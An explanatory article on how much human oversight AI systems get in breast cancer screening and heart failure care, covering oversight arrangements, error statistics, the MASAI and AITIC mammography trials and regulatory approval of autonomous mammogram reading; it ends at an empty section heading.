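# AI decisions with little human oversight in cancer detection and heart failure care

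## How much a clinician still decides, and how errors are counted

Most medical software gives clinicians information and lets them decide, but a smaller group of systems makes the decision. Some report a mammogram as normal, or discharge a patient whose mole looks harmless, without a doctor looking at the case first. Others, still in testing, use sensor readings and patients' own reports to work out changes to heart drug doses. Software controls treatment outright in only a small share of research. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of 8,532 registered studies, counted 184 in which the output directly changes a setting such as an infusion rate without anyone having to authorise each adjustment. That number is rough, since counting by a different label in the same records gives only six.

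An AI system for cancer detection mostly makes one judgement about one image, while a system for heart failure care makes a long series of small judgements about a patient whose condition keeps changing. Comparing them requires knowing who can stop the software in each case and what would count as evidence that it had gone wrong.

### Four arrangements of oversight

In *advisory use*, the software gives information and a clinician decides every case. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., The BMJ, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. The doctor can overrule the tool, but has to document why and risks liability if the tool turns out to be right.

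Under *case-by-case approval*, the software proposes a decision and a clinician must approve it before it takes effect. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model (software that reads and writes text) that assembles a patient's earlier results, drafts an order and queues it for sign-off. The clinician has the same power as the endocrinologist, but starts from a finished decision and can agree to it with one click.

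*Partial autonomy* means that the software decides some cases alone and passes the rest to a clinician. DERM, a British system that analyses magnified photographs of skin lesions, can work this way. As NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use* explains, patients whose lesions DERM identifies as benign leave the urgent cancer pathway, and a dermatologist reviews the lesions it identifies as cancerous or pre-cancerous. (NICE is the body that advises the National Health Service on which treatments and technologies to use.)

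With *monitored autonomy*, the software decides all cases within its remit, and people or other software monitor its overall performance. A clinician sees an individual decision only if something prompts a review. *ADVOCATE*, a programme run by ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, aims for something close to this. Its AI agents would adjust heart patients' medication and appointments by themselves, and a second AI, an "overseer", would monitor the agents once they are in use.

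People apply the phrase "human in the loop" to nearly all of these arrangements. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) quote a typical definition that requires only human input "at some level". Both the endocrinologist and a manager who reads a monthly report meet that definition. The dermatologist behind DERM is in the loop for patients the software passes on but not for those it discharges. Wilson and colleagues attribute the confusion to two meanings of "in the loop". Someone whom a friend keeps in the loop receives information and normally doesn't act on it. In robotics, the operator's instructions go back to the machine and change what it does. Wilson and colleagues consider it more useful to ask whether the machine acts unless someone stops it or waits until someone tells it to proceed.

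Finer vocabularies exist, but they group the cases differently. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, use "human-in-the-loop" for any set-up where staff review an output before anyone uses it, which merges advisory use with case-by-case approval. Their "human-on-the-loop" covers software that acts first, with staff checking afterwards. Even their "automated" category includes a way to hand difficult cases to a person.

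*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes two ways to stop a radiology tool. A radiologist who disagrees with one output changes that report, while a clinical lead who sees a bad pattern suspends the tool for the affected patients. Under monitored autonomy, the power to suspend is in practice the only one left. The drawback, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), is that people who review aggregate performance see harm to an individual late. Having the formal power to suspend a tool also doesn't ensure that an overseer can use it effectively. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* says that overseers need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene.

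### One image, or a long run of doses

Software that checks a mammogram or a photograph of a mole assesses the image once. If it raises a false alarm, further tests find nothing and reveal the mistake within weeks. If it misses a cancer, the patient feels well and receives a normal result. The tumour may be noticed as a lump months later or found at the next screening round. Until then, nothing distinguishes this patient from the thousands whom the software cleared correctly.

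In heart failure, the heart pumps or fills too poorly to meet the body's needs. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) estimates that 1–3% of adults have it, and that fewer than 60% of patients are alive five years after diagnosis. Blood backs up behind the heart and fluid collects in the lungs, legs and belly, hence the older name "congestive" heart failure. Decompensation is a worsening that needs urgent treatment, usually because fluid has built up. Because it can develop over weeks, the society's August 2026 guideline replaced the term "acute" heart failure with "decompensated".

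Diuretics, drugs that make the kidneys remove fluid, are the quickest remedy at home for fluid build-up. In *Nurse led titration of guideline-directed medical therapy for heart failure*, Gori, Barisone and colleagues (2026) tell nurses to watch for a weight gain of 2 kg or more in two days. When fluid has built up, nurses raise the diuretic dose by 50–100%, aiming for a loss of 0.5–1 kg a day. Too low a dose leaves the patient breathless and at risk of hospital admission, while too high a dose causes dehydration, lowers blood pressure and disturbs the balance of salts in the blood.

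Diuretics relieve symptoms. For patients whose heart pumps weakly, four other classes of drug, together called guideline-directed medical therapy, reduce deaths and hospital stays. The European society now prefers the term "foundational medical therapy", though papers from 2026 still use the older name. A weak pump means a low ejection fraction, the share of blood that the main chamber pushes out at each beat. The society has raised the cutoff from 40% to 50%. The limits in the last column below come from Gori and colleagues. "Filtration" in that column is the estimated amount of blood the kidneys clean, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size.

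| Drug class | What it does | Main danger | Limits for starting or raising the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE inhibitors and their relatives, ARBs and ARNIs | Relax the blood vessels by blocking a hormone system that tightens them | Low blood pressure; also kidney injury and high potassium | Upper blood pressure above 100 mmHg, filtration above 30, potassium below 5.5 mmol/L |
| Beta-blockers | Shield the heart from stress hormones and slow it | Slow pulse | Pulse above 60, upper blood pressure above 100, no sign of growing congestion |
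| Mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists (MRAs) | Block a hormone that makes the kidneys hold on to salt and shed potassium | High potassium, which can disturb the heart's rhythm | Potassium below 5.5, filtration above 30, upper blood pressure above 100 |
| SGLT2 inhibitors | Make the kidneys pass sugar into the urine, and water with it | Fluid loss and a drop in kidney function, chiefly in a patient who is already ill or dry | Filtration above 25, upper blood pressure above 100 |

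Clinicians start most of these drugs at a low dose and increase it by titration, which means changing a dose in steps while checking that the patient tolerates it. The beta-blocker bisoprolol, for instance, starts at 1.25 mg a day and has a target of 10 mg. The 2026 European guideline, as reproduced by Guideline Central (2026), calls for a step at least every one to two weeks, guided by symptoms, vital signs and blood tests. SGLT2 inhibitors are the exception, because patients start on the full dose. Each step on the other drugs can cause problems within days. The drugs also interact, so if blood pressure falls after an ACE inhibitor, the right response may be to reduce the diuretic.

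Experts disagree on the limits. Gori and colleagues would raise a beta-blocker dose only at a pulse above 60. Bellicini (2026) argues in *Bradycardia, Hyperkalemia, Renal Dysfunction, and Hypoglycemia in Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy* that an alert patient without symptoms can safely go up a dose with a pulse below 50, and that only fainting should prevent the increase. More broadly, Bellicini objects that doctors stop life-saving drugs because of expected effects of the treatment. A clinician can decide patient by patient, but someone has to choose a number for deterministic rules, meaning fixed program logic that always gives the same output for the same input.

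Doing nothing is also an error here, and a common one. In EVOLUTION HF, a study that Gori and colleagues cite, 28.2% of patients who started an ARNI reached the target dose within a year, compared with 7.2% for beta-blockers and 5.1% for MRAs. Prescribing has improved faster than dosing. *Heart failure with reduced ejection fraction in Sweden* (Lindberg, Uijl and colleagues, 2026) found that 60% of registry patients were on all four drug classes by 2023. Close follow-up seems to help a good deal. *Implementation of Medical Therapy in Different Stages of Heart Failure* reports that 91% of patients at a specialist clinic in Vienna had reached at least half the target dose in every recommended class after a year. Slow pulse and low blood pressure each appeared in 4% of patients, and severe kidney impairment in 5%. The contrast with EVOLUTION HF is only suggestive, because half the target dose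 is easier to reach than the full dose and a specialist clinic is not ordinary care.

For software that acts before anyone reviews it, Poursoltan and colleagues propose asking whether someone detects the error in time to correct it. In heart failure this can happen, provided the patient is weighed and has the blood test. For a missed cancer there is usually no such measurement to take.

### Counting the errors

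Suppose software examines 10,000 people, of whom 100 have cancer. These counts are invented.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Software clears | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Negative predictive value is the share of people with a negative result who do not have the disease.

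- Sensitivity = 90 / (90 + 10) = 90%
- Specificity = 9,405 / (9,405 + 495) = 95%
- Negative predictive value = 9,405 / (9,405 + 10) = 99.9%

For a patient who has just received an all-clear, negative predictive value is the number that matters. It is also the easiest to misread, because it depends on how common the disease is. With p for the share of people who have the disease,

negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − p) / [specificity × (1 − p) + (1 − sensitivity) × p].

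In the table, the share of people with cancer (p) is 1%, and about one in 940 people cleared has cancer. NICE puts the share among urgent skin referrals in the UK at 6%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, one in every 150 people cleared in that group would have cancer. A program that cleared all 10,000 people in the table without looking at any images would still have a negative predictive value of 99%, so a high value means little unless the sensitivity is also given.

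Breast screening also uses two other measures, recall and interval cancers. Recall means calling a screened woman back for further tests. If every flag in the table led to a recall, 5.85% of those screened would come back, and about 15% of them would have cancer. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screen. Investigators rely on interval cancers because they can't count the table's 10 missed cancers at the time of screening, when women with normal results don't have biopsies. The measure includes some cancers that grew after the screen and could not have been seen, and it leaves out some missed cancers that grow so slowly that they are found only at the next round.

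Trials that compare a new screening method with the old one often aim to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse by more than a margin set in advance. Suppose the old method leaves 2 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the investigators choose a margin of 0.5 per 1,000. The new method passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference, new minus old, is below 0.5. A small trial can find identical rates in both groups and still fail, because its interval is wide. A method that passes can still be worse than the old one, since this margin allows any increase of fewer than 50 interval cancers per 100,000 women. Whether such an increase is acceptable is a matter of judgement rather than statistics.

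Small studies of drug-dosing software may report no harm even when the true rate of harm is above zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addresses this problem for surgeons reporting complication rates of zero, and the same reasoning applies to the software. If each case has a probability p of harm, the chance of n harmless cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on p of roughly 3/n once n is above 30, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 cases without harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1% by this bound. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without harm.

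The cases must also be independent. Ten dose changes in each of 40 patients make 400 decisions, which gives a bound of 3/400, or 0.75%. But if the risk depends on the patient, for example because the software fails to account for weak kidneys, then the count should be 40 and the bound is 7.5%. The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed the harm, which is false for a cancer missed last month.

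If a sensor warns of decompensation, a nurse raises the diuretic dose and the patient stays well, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that this alone can lower a system's apparent accuracy, and that the fall resembles drift, a change in performance after deployment because patients, equipment or practice have changed. Randomising patients to care with or without the alerts is the clearest way to find out whether they help.

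### For and against taking the clinician out

The case for less oversight begins with staff shortages. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* put the UK's shortage of consultant radiologists at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, and forecast that it would reach 40% by 2030. About four in five heads of department knew of patients who had deteriorated because of the resulting delays. Nearly a million scan results in England took longer than a month, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years*. The American College of Cardiology's *Almost Half of US Counties Have No Cardiologists* (2024) reported that 22 million people in the United States live in a county without a cardiologist, and that the average round trip to the nearest one is 87 miles. Advisory software has so far done little to relieve these shortages. Among UK radiology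 departments that use AI to help interpret images, nearly three-quarters told the college that it had no effect on their workload, which is unsurprising if a radiologist still has to read every image.

Supporters of autonomy can also argue that human review is often weak. The legal scholar Price, as summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), blames rushed working conditions and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong.

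A clinician's error affects one patient at a time, while a fault in widely used software affects every patient who fits the pattern. A clinician may also know something missing from the data, such as that the patient stopped eating last week. Removing the clinician makes most sense where errors surface early and someone can reverse them. Screening, where AI has the most autonomy, does not fit that description well.

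The shortage has other remedies. Gori and colleagues want trained nurses to raise doses of heart failure drugs under a protocol, with a cardiologist approving each change. In Britain, the college estimates that the £362 million the NHS spent in 2025 on outside firms, overtime schemes and temporary radiologists would have paid more than 3,000 consultants, which is more than the whole shortfall. But training consultants takes years, and there is already a backlog of scans.

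## Breast screening in Sweden with one radiologist instead of two

European screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists each judge whether a mammogram looks suspicious. Doubtful cases go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide whether to recall the woman. Vejborg, who heads the Copenhagen region's programme, says in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) that a single reading takes one to three minutes. Radiologists spend nearly all of this time on healthy women, since about 995 of every 1,000 screens in Sweden find no cancer. Some cancers are missed even with two readers, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20–30% of interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) on the previous mammogram.

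The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, known as MASAI, tested whether software could make most second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022 it randomised 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden, half to double reading and half to reading with AI support. Only 172 women declined to take part, and the analysis covers 105,915. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the AI group's mammograms were handled:

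1. Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its settings aim to put about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 go to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 go to two. The riskiest 1% or so carry an extra warning, and the trial told radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
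3. The radiologist sees the score from the start but first reads the images without further help. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologist then switches on marks that highlight suspicious areas.
4. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her or refers the case to a consensus meeting.

If the software produced no score, as happened in 368 examinations, the woman got ordinary double reading.

The software's role in diagnosis is advisory, because a radiologist decides every case, but the software alone determines how many radiologists initially read each mammogram. A low-scoring mammogram gets a second opinion only if the first reader, who already knows the score is low, asks for one. Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores so that they would recall fewer healthy women with low scores and overlook fewer cancers in women with high ones. The drawback is that a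 cancer with a mistakenly low score goes to a single reader who has been primed to expect no cancer.

### What the trial found

Hernström and colleagues reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. The interval cancers took longer to count. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported them in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in The Lancet. Numbers in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

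| | AI-supported reading | Double reading | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |
| Recalls | 1,110 (2.1% of women) | 1,027 (1.9%) | Ratio 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| False positives | 772 (1.5% of women) | 765 (1.4%) | Ratio 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338, or 6.4 per 1,000 (5.7–7.1) | 262, or 5.0 per 1,000 (4.4–5.6) | Ratio 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
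| Interval cancers | 82, or 1.55 per 1,000 (1.23–1.92) | 93, or 1.76 per 1,000 (1.42–2.15) | Ratio 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) | p = 0.031 |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | p = 0.88 |

The saving in readings is close to the maximum, about one half, that a programme could achieve with a radiologist still reading every mammogram. Extra recalls reduce the saving slightly. Vejborg estimates that one follow-up examination, with ultrasound and perhaps a biopsy, takes as much work as 30 to 50 readings. On that estimate, the 83 additional recalls in the AI group took as much work as roughly 2,500 to 4,200 readings, compared with the 48,444 readings saved.

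Press reports give different figures for the gain in detection. The 29% figure compares the number of cancers found at screening, 338 in the AI group and 262 with double reading. ecancer also mentions a 9% increase, which is the relative rise in sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening out of all those that came to light then or in the following two years. Sensitivity was 80.5% (338 of 420) in the AI group and 73.8% (262 of 355) with double reading, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. An older figure of 20% comes from the trial's interim safety analysis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 with double reading among the first 80,033 women, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that detection improved later because the radiologists got used to the software.

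### Why 12% fewer interval cancers is not a proven reduction

MASAI's primary outcome was the interval cancer rate, with a non-inferiority margin of 20%, or a ratio of 1.20. The upper end of the confidence interval was 1.18, so AI-supported reading narrowly met the margin.

The same interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, and the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. At the double-reading rate, that is a range from about 62 fewer per 100,000 women to about 32 more. The 12% difference comes from a gap of 11 cancers, and the p-value of 0.41 means that two equally good methods would produce a gap at least that wide in about four out of ten trials.

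ecancer nonetheless reported that AI-supported mammography "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening. The Lancet paper is more careful. In a passage that Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, quotes, Gommers and colleagues say that the study "was not powered to show superiority". The investigators recruited about 100,000 women because the non-inferiority test needed that many. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial with an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction would need more than a million.

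The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. The AI group had 75 invasive cancers against 89 in the control group, 38 that were larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced against 48, and 43 of the more aggressive molecular types against 59. It is encouraging that all three counts were lower in the AI group, but the categories overlap, since one large, aggressive, invasive tumour counts in all three. The largest difference, 16 cancers, is only about 1.6 times the standard deviation expected from chance. Gommers and colleagues present the figures as descriptive, not as a statistical test.

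### Were the extra cancers worth finding?

The AI group had 420 cancers and the double-reading group 355, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce between randomised groups. Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers than double reading, but only 11 fewer appeared in the AI group over the next two years. Some of the other 65 were probably tumours that would have surfaced at the next screen or later. Others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused symptoms or death. A woman with such a cancer can go through surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry without benefit.

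Doctors can't tell which patients are overdiagnosed. Published estimates of how common overdiagnosis is in breast screening range from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on study design, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Overdiagnosis also makes a screening test look better than it is, because every harmless cancer it finds raises its measured sensitivity. If the AI group had contained only 355 cancers, with the same 82 missed, its sensitivity would have been about 77% instead of 80.5%.

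Hernström and colleagues address the worry about overdiagnosis by looking at the kinds of cancer found. The cancers most likely to be overdiagnosed are low-grade in situ cancers, in which the cells look only mildly abnormal and remain inside the milk ducts. Each group had three of these. In situ cancers rose overall from 45 to 68, but about half of the increase was high-grade disease, which often becomes invasive. The other 53 extra cancers were already invasive. Detection of triple-negative cancer, an aggressive type with fewer treatment options, rose from 6 to 16. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, notes that most of the additional tumours were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit.

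Overdiagnosed cancers are also small and rarely spread, which weakens that last argument. Among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in grade I, the slowest-growing kind, from 67 to 100. The number found at stage 2 or above hardly differed (73 against 76). The next screening round would be more informative, because if the software brought diagnoses forward, women from the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find, especially advanced ones. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told ecancer that studies of later rounds would help to settle the long-term benefits and risks.

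MASAI has no data on deaths either. Lång told Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality", and screening researchers rely on it because a trial of deaths would take far longer. But MASAI established only that AI-supported reading is not much worse than double reading on this measure. That gives good reason to think the new method won't lead to more deaths, but much weaker reason to think it will prevent any.

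### Other countries, machines and readers

All the women lived in one part of Sweden, all the mammograms came from one model of GE Healthcare machine, and one version of one program scored them. The trial did not record race or ethnicity, though Hernström and colleagues note that up to 35% of the target population has an immigrant background. Of the sixteen radiologists who read the mammograms, eleven read more than 5,000 examinations a year, and all but two had over five years' experience. Experience probably matters more when no colleague can catch an oversight.

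The comparison with double reading limits how far the result applies elsewhere. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to save. For that reason Amy Patel, one of three American radiologists interviewed by Hall (2026) in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wants separate studies with single readers. Another, Wendie Berg, responds to the concern about a narrow test population. She says researchers have validated Transpara widely, across different populations and types of equipment. That validation supports the software's accuracy but doesn't show how radiologists in another country would act on its scores, and MASAI's results came from the software and the radiologists together. Norway's public health institute (FHI) is now testing Transpara in its own national programme, in a study described in its *AIMS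 Norway*.

The software also changes faster than trials can test it. MASAI used version 1.7, and Copenhagen started with the same version but has since moved to 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the two on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, so more of them would get two readers under MASAI's rules. It gave the top score to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version. The upgrade seems to help sort cancers that radiologists already find, with no visible gain on those they miss.

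Nearly five years passed between MASAI's first screen and the publication of its interval cancer rate. A hospital that installs a new version of the software today would have to wait about as long for the same evidence. Recall and detection rates are available much sooner, but they would not show a rise in missed cancers if the software were also finding more harmless ones.

### Adoption in Sweden and Denmark

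Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm replaced one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram with AI in June 2023, before results on interval cancers were available. It did this for all women, not just those with low scores. Nicholls reports in *One AI, one radiologist* that the hospital had first tested the approach on 55,581 women in its own study, ScreenTrustCAD. One radiologist with AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. Since the change, recalls have fallen by 26%, cancer detection has risen by 12.2%, and radiologists no longer work evenings and weekends to clear the backlog.

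By May 2025, six of Sweden's 21 regions planned to introduce AI-supported mammography, according to a list in *AI-stöd vid Mammografi* (Sjödin, 2025). They included Skåne, where MASAI took place. In early 2026, Lång said in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that many regions had begun and she expected more to join.

The main benefit of replacing one of the two radiologists with AI is that it frees radiologists' time, which Region Skåne cannot easily buy. *Artificiell intelligens vid bröstcancerscreening med mammografi* (2024), an opinion from the region's council on medical methods, accepted AI with one radiologist as a replacement for double reading but found no cost saving in any scenario it examined. The software licence costs more than the minute or two of a radiologist's time that it saves per woman.

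The Copenhagen region started earlier, in November 2021. For women with low scores, the software is the first reader and one radiologist is the second. Everyone else gets two radiologists. In the first year, about two-thirds of examinations had low scores, which cut the reading workload by 33.5%. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* reports that cancer detection rose from 0.70% to 0.82% of women screened, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%.

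The study compared one period with the next without randomisation, so other changes could have contributed to the results. For example, a longer gap between screens gives more cancers time to develop. Vejborg checked this by comparing women with similar gaps. Among those last screened between 2.33 and 2.66 years earlier, detection still rose from 0.64% to 0.96%. The share of in situ cancers also rose, as in MASAI. In February 2026, more than four years after the switch, Vejborg still listed interval cancers as the next thing to report.

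### What a radiologist still adds

A radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial cannot show how the software would perform alone. Jessie Gommers, the first author, told ecancer, "Our study does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

Radiologists in the trial were instructed to recall all women in the extra-high-risk category except obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues credit the radiologists' screening of these cases with keeping false positives low.

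In Copenhagen, radiologists reading alone recalled 215 women from 53,438 examinations that the software had scored as low risk, and 14 of these women had cancer. According to Vejborg, all 14 cancers were new or had changed since the previous mammogram, which the radiologist could look at but the software could not. Without a radiologist, the 14 women with cancer would have received an all-clear, and 201 women without cancer would have avoided a recall. These figures leave out any cancers that both the software and the radiologist missed.

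Two studies in which software read every mammogram had different results. Vejborg's group ran version 1.7 on 114,421 old Danish examinations, with the threshold set to match the radiologists' sensitivity, and false positives rose from 2,107 to 5,825. In the "AI-only" strand of ScreenTrustCAD, in Stockholm, software found 246 cancers, almost as many as two radiologists, with about half the recalls. The programs may have differed in quality, but the procedures also differed. In Stockholm, two radiologists discussed the software's flags at a consensus meeting and decided which women to recall, whereas the Danish simulation counted every flag as a recall. The Stockholm result therefore supports letting software choose which mammograms people look at, but it provides little evidence about letting software order recalls.

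Region Skåne's companion opinion of the same title limits the use of software as the only initial reader to research, because the region's council judged that software detects cancer no better than two radiologists and perhaps worse. The council wrote this in 2024, before the MASAI interval cancer results, but those results would not have answered its objection. Answering it requires a trial such as Spain's AITIC, in which no radiologist reads the mammograms with the lowest scores.

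## Mammograms reported as normal with no human reader

AITIC, a trial in the public screening programme in Córdoba, Spain, tested having software report nearly two-thirds of mammograms as normal without a radiologist opening them. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the results in Nature Medicine in March 2026. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, they analysed 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 who had routine screening between March 2022 and January 2024.

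The software was Transpara 1.7, the version used in the MASAI trial in Sweden. In this partly autonomous routine, examinations with a risk score of 1 to 7 out of 10 were reported as normal with no human reader, and two radiologists read those that scored 8 to 10 with the software's help.

Two radiologists working without AI also read every examination in the trial, including those with low scores, so they could still recall a woman whose cancer the software had missed. This also let the investigators count the software's misses, though only those that a radiologist could see. Because each woman went through both routines, chance differences between groups of women could not distort the comparison. The investigators calculated that about 27,000 women were enough.

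| | Double reading | AI routine | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 | 63.6% fewer |
| Cancers found | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) | 15.2% more |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% | 14.8% more |
| False positives | 4.2% | 4.8% | |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.19% | 13.23% | |

These figures imply about 1,500 recalls under double reading and 1,720 under the AI routine, so the AI routine found 30 more cancers with roughly 220 more recalls. If a follow-up examination takes as much work as 30 to 50 readings, as Vejborg estimates for Copenhagen, the extra recalls offset between a sixth and a little over a quarter of the readings saved.

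### Did the AI routine pass its test?

Reports differ on whether AITIC showed non-inferiority for recall rate. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, writes that it did, while OncoDaily reports that it did not. OncoDaily gives the non-inferiority margin as a relative difference of 5% for both cancer detection and recall.

The AI routine passed the test on detection, since the margin allowed it to find up to 5% fewer cancers and it found 15.2% more, which was also enough to show superiority (p < 0.001). It failed on recall, which rose by 14.8%. The margin was 5%, and a confidence interval that contains 14.8% cannot end below that. Allegretto's version would be right only if the margin had been five percentage points, which would have allowed the recall rate to double. The reduction in workload needed no such test, because it follows from the number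 of examinations that the software cleared.

The results also depended on the type of mammogram. The programme screened 13,968 women with tomosynthesis, often called 3D mammography, in which the machine takes X-rays from several angles and a computer assembles them into thin slices. The other 17,333 had ordinary 2D mammograms. In 2D, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recall by 1.3 percentage points. In 3D, neither changed much. Only the fall in workload was similar for both types, at 62.1% in 2D and 65.5% in 3D, although Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* describes the results as consistent across both. A programme that already uses 3D would therefore save about as much reading time as one that uses 2D, but would probably not find more cancers.

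### The cancers in the cleared examinations

The two routines together found 252 cancers. The AI routine found 54 that double reading missed, and missed 24 that double reading found. Eleven of those 24 were in the 19,917 examinations that the software had cleared. The software had sent the other 13 to radiologists, who read them with its help and did not recall the women.

Eleven cancers in 19,917 examinations is about one in 1,800, a negative predictive value of 99.94%. The rarity of cancer does not fully explain this result, because the same number of examinations chosen at random would have contained about 126 of the 198 cancers that double reading found.

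ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) repeats the investigators' argument, which compares the 11 cancers missed with AI to the 54 missed without it. This comparison is weaker support for autonomy than it looks. The 11 cancers were missed because mammograms were left unread, but the 54 extra cancers were all in examinations that radiologists read with the software's help. A programme could give radiologists that help and still have one of them look at every low-scoring mammogram, as MASAI did.

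However, a single radiologist would have caught only about six of the 11 cancers. ScreenPoint reports that only one of the two ordinary readers had spotted the cancer in 91% of these cases, which must mean ten of the 11. At one to three minutes a reading, a radiologist would need between 330 and 1,000 hours to read all 19,917 examinations once, or roughly 55 to 170 hours for each cancer caught. Where patients with symptoms wait weeks for a scan result, radiologists might well do more good by spending those hours on their scans.

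Nine of the 11 cancers were in 3D examinations. The software cleared roughly 9,100 examinations in 3D and 10,800 in 2D, so chance alone would seldom produce such an uneven split. This doesn't necessarily mean the software is worse at 3D, because radiologists tend to see more cancers on 3D images and so would have found more of its misses there. Allegretto reports that the investigators want further studies of AI on 3D mammograms.

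The trial did not measure interval cancers, and OncoDaily says the trial's paired design made this impossible. Doctors investigated a woman if either routine raised a suspicion, so the cancers that surfaced later were mostly ones both routines had missed, and they cannot show which routine is safer. Counting them would still be useful, because the figure of 11 excludes every cancer in the cleared group that the software and both ordinary readers missed.

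### Vara's certificate

ScreenPoint states that Transpara's current European certificate does not cover autonomous use. On 2 September 2026, Vara, a competitor in Berlin, announced a certificate that does. Vara (2026) describes it as a Class IIb CE certification. A device needs CE certification before it can be sold in the European Union, and Class IIb is the second-highest of four risk classes. The certification allows Vara's software to report examinations it classifies as clearly normal without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist must read each of the remaining examinations.

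The certificate applies to organised population screening. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that it does not cover women with symptoms or diagnostic work. Vara's product is certified for 2D and 3D mammograms, but the company does not say whether the permission to clear mammograms alone covers both. The Next Web also notes that Vara has not named the notified body, the independent organisation that assesses a device for certification. Information about the exact scope therefore comes from the company itself.

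In October 2025, before this approval, Vara received a certificate for its software to act as an independent second reader (Vara, 2025). Combined with the words "at least one radiologist" in the later approval, this appears to permit a programme in which no mammogram has two human readers unless someone refers it for discussion.

Vara names no programme that uses the software to clear mammograms without a human reader. In a longer post on the day of the announcement, it wrote that screening programmes "will not adopt autonomous triage in clinical practice tomorrow". National rules are an obstacle, including in Germany, where Vara's software already handles more than half of the screening programme. The binding German guideline requires two radiologists to read every mammogram independently, according to Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer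 detection in population-based mammography screening*. The impartial members of the G-BA (2025), the committee that decides what Germany's public health insurers cover, expect that even adding automated AI to double reading would require an official scientific assessment. The NHS also requires two human readers, according to Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

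### How ATMON is meant to stop the software

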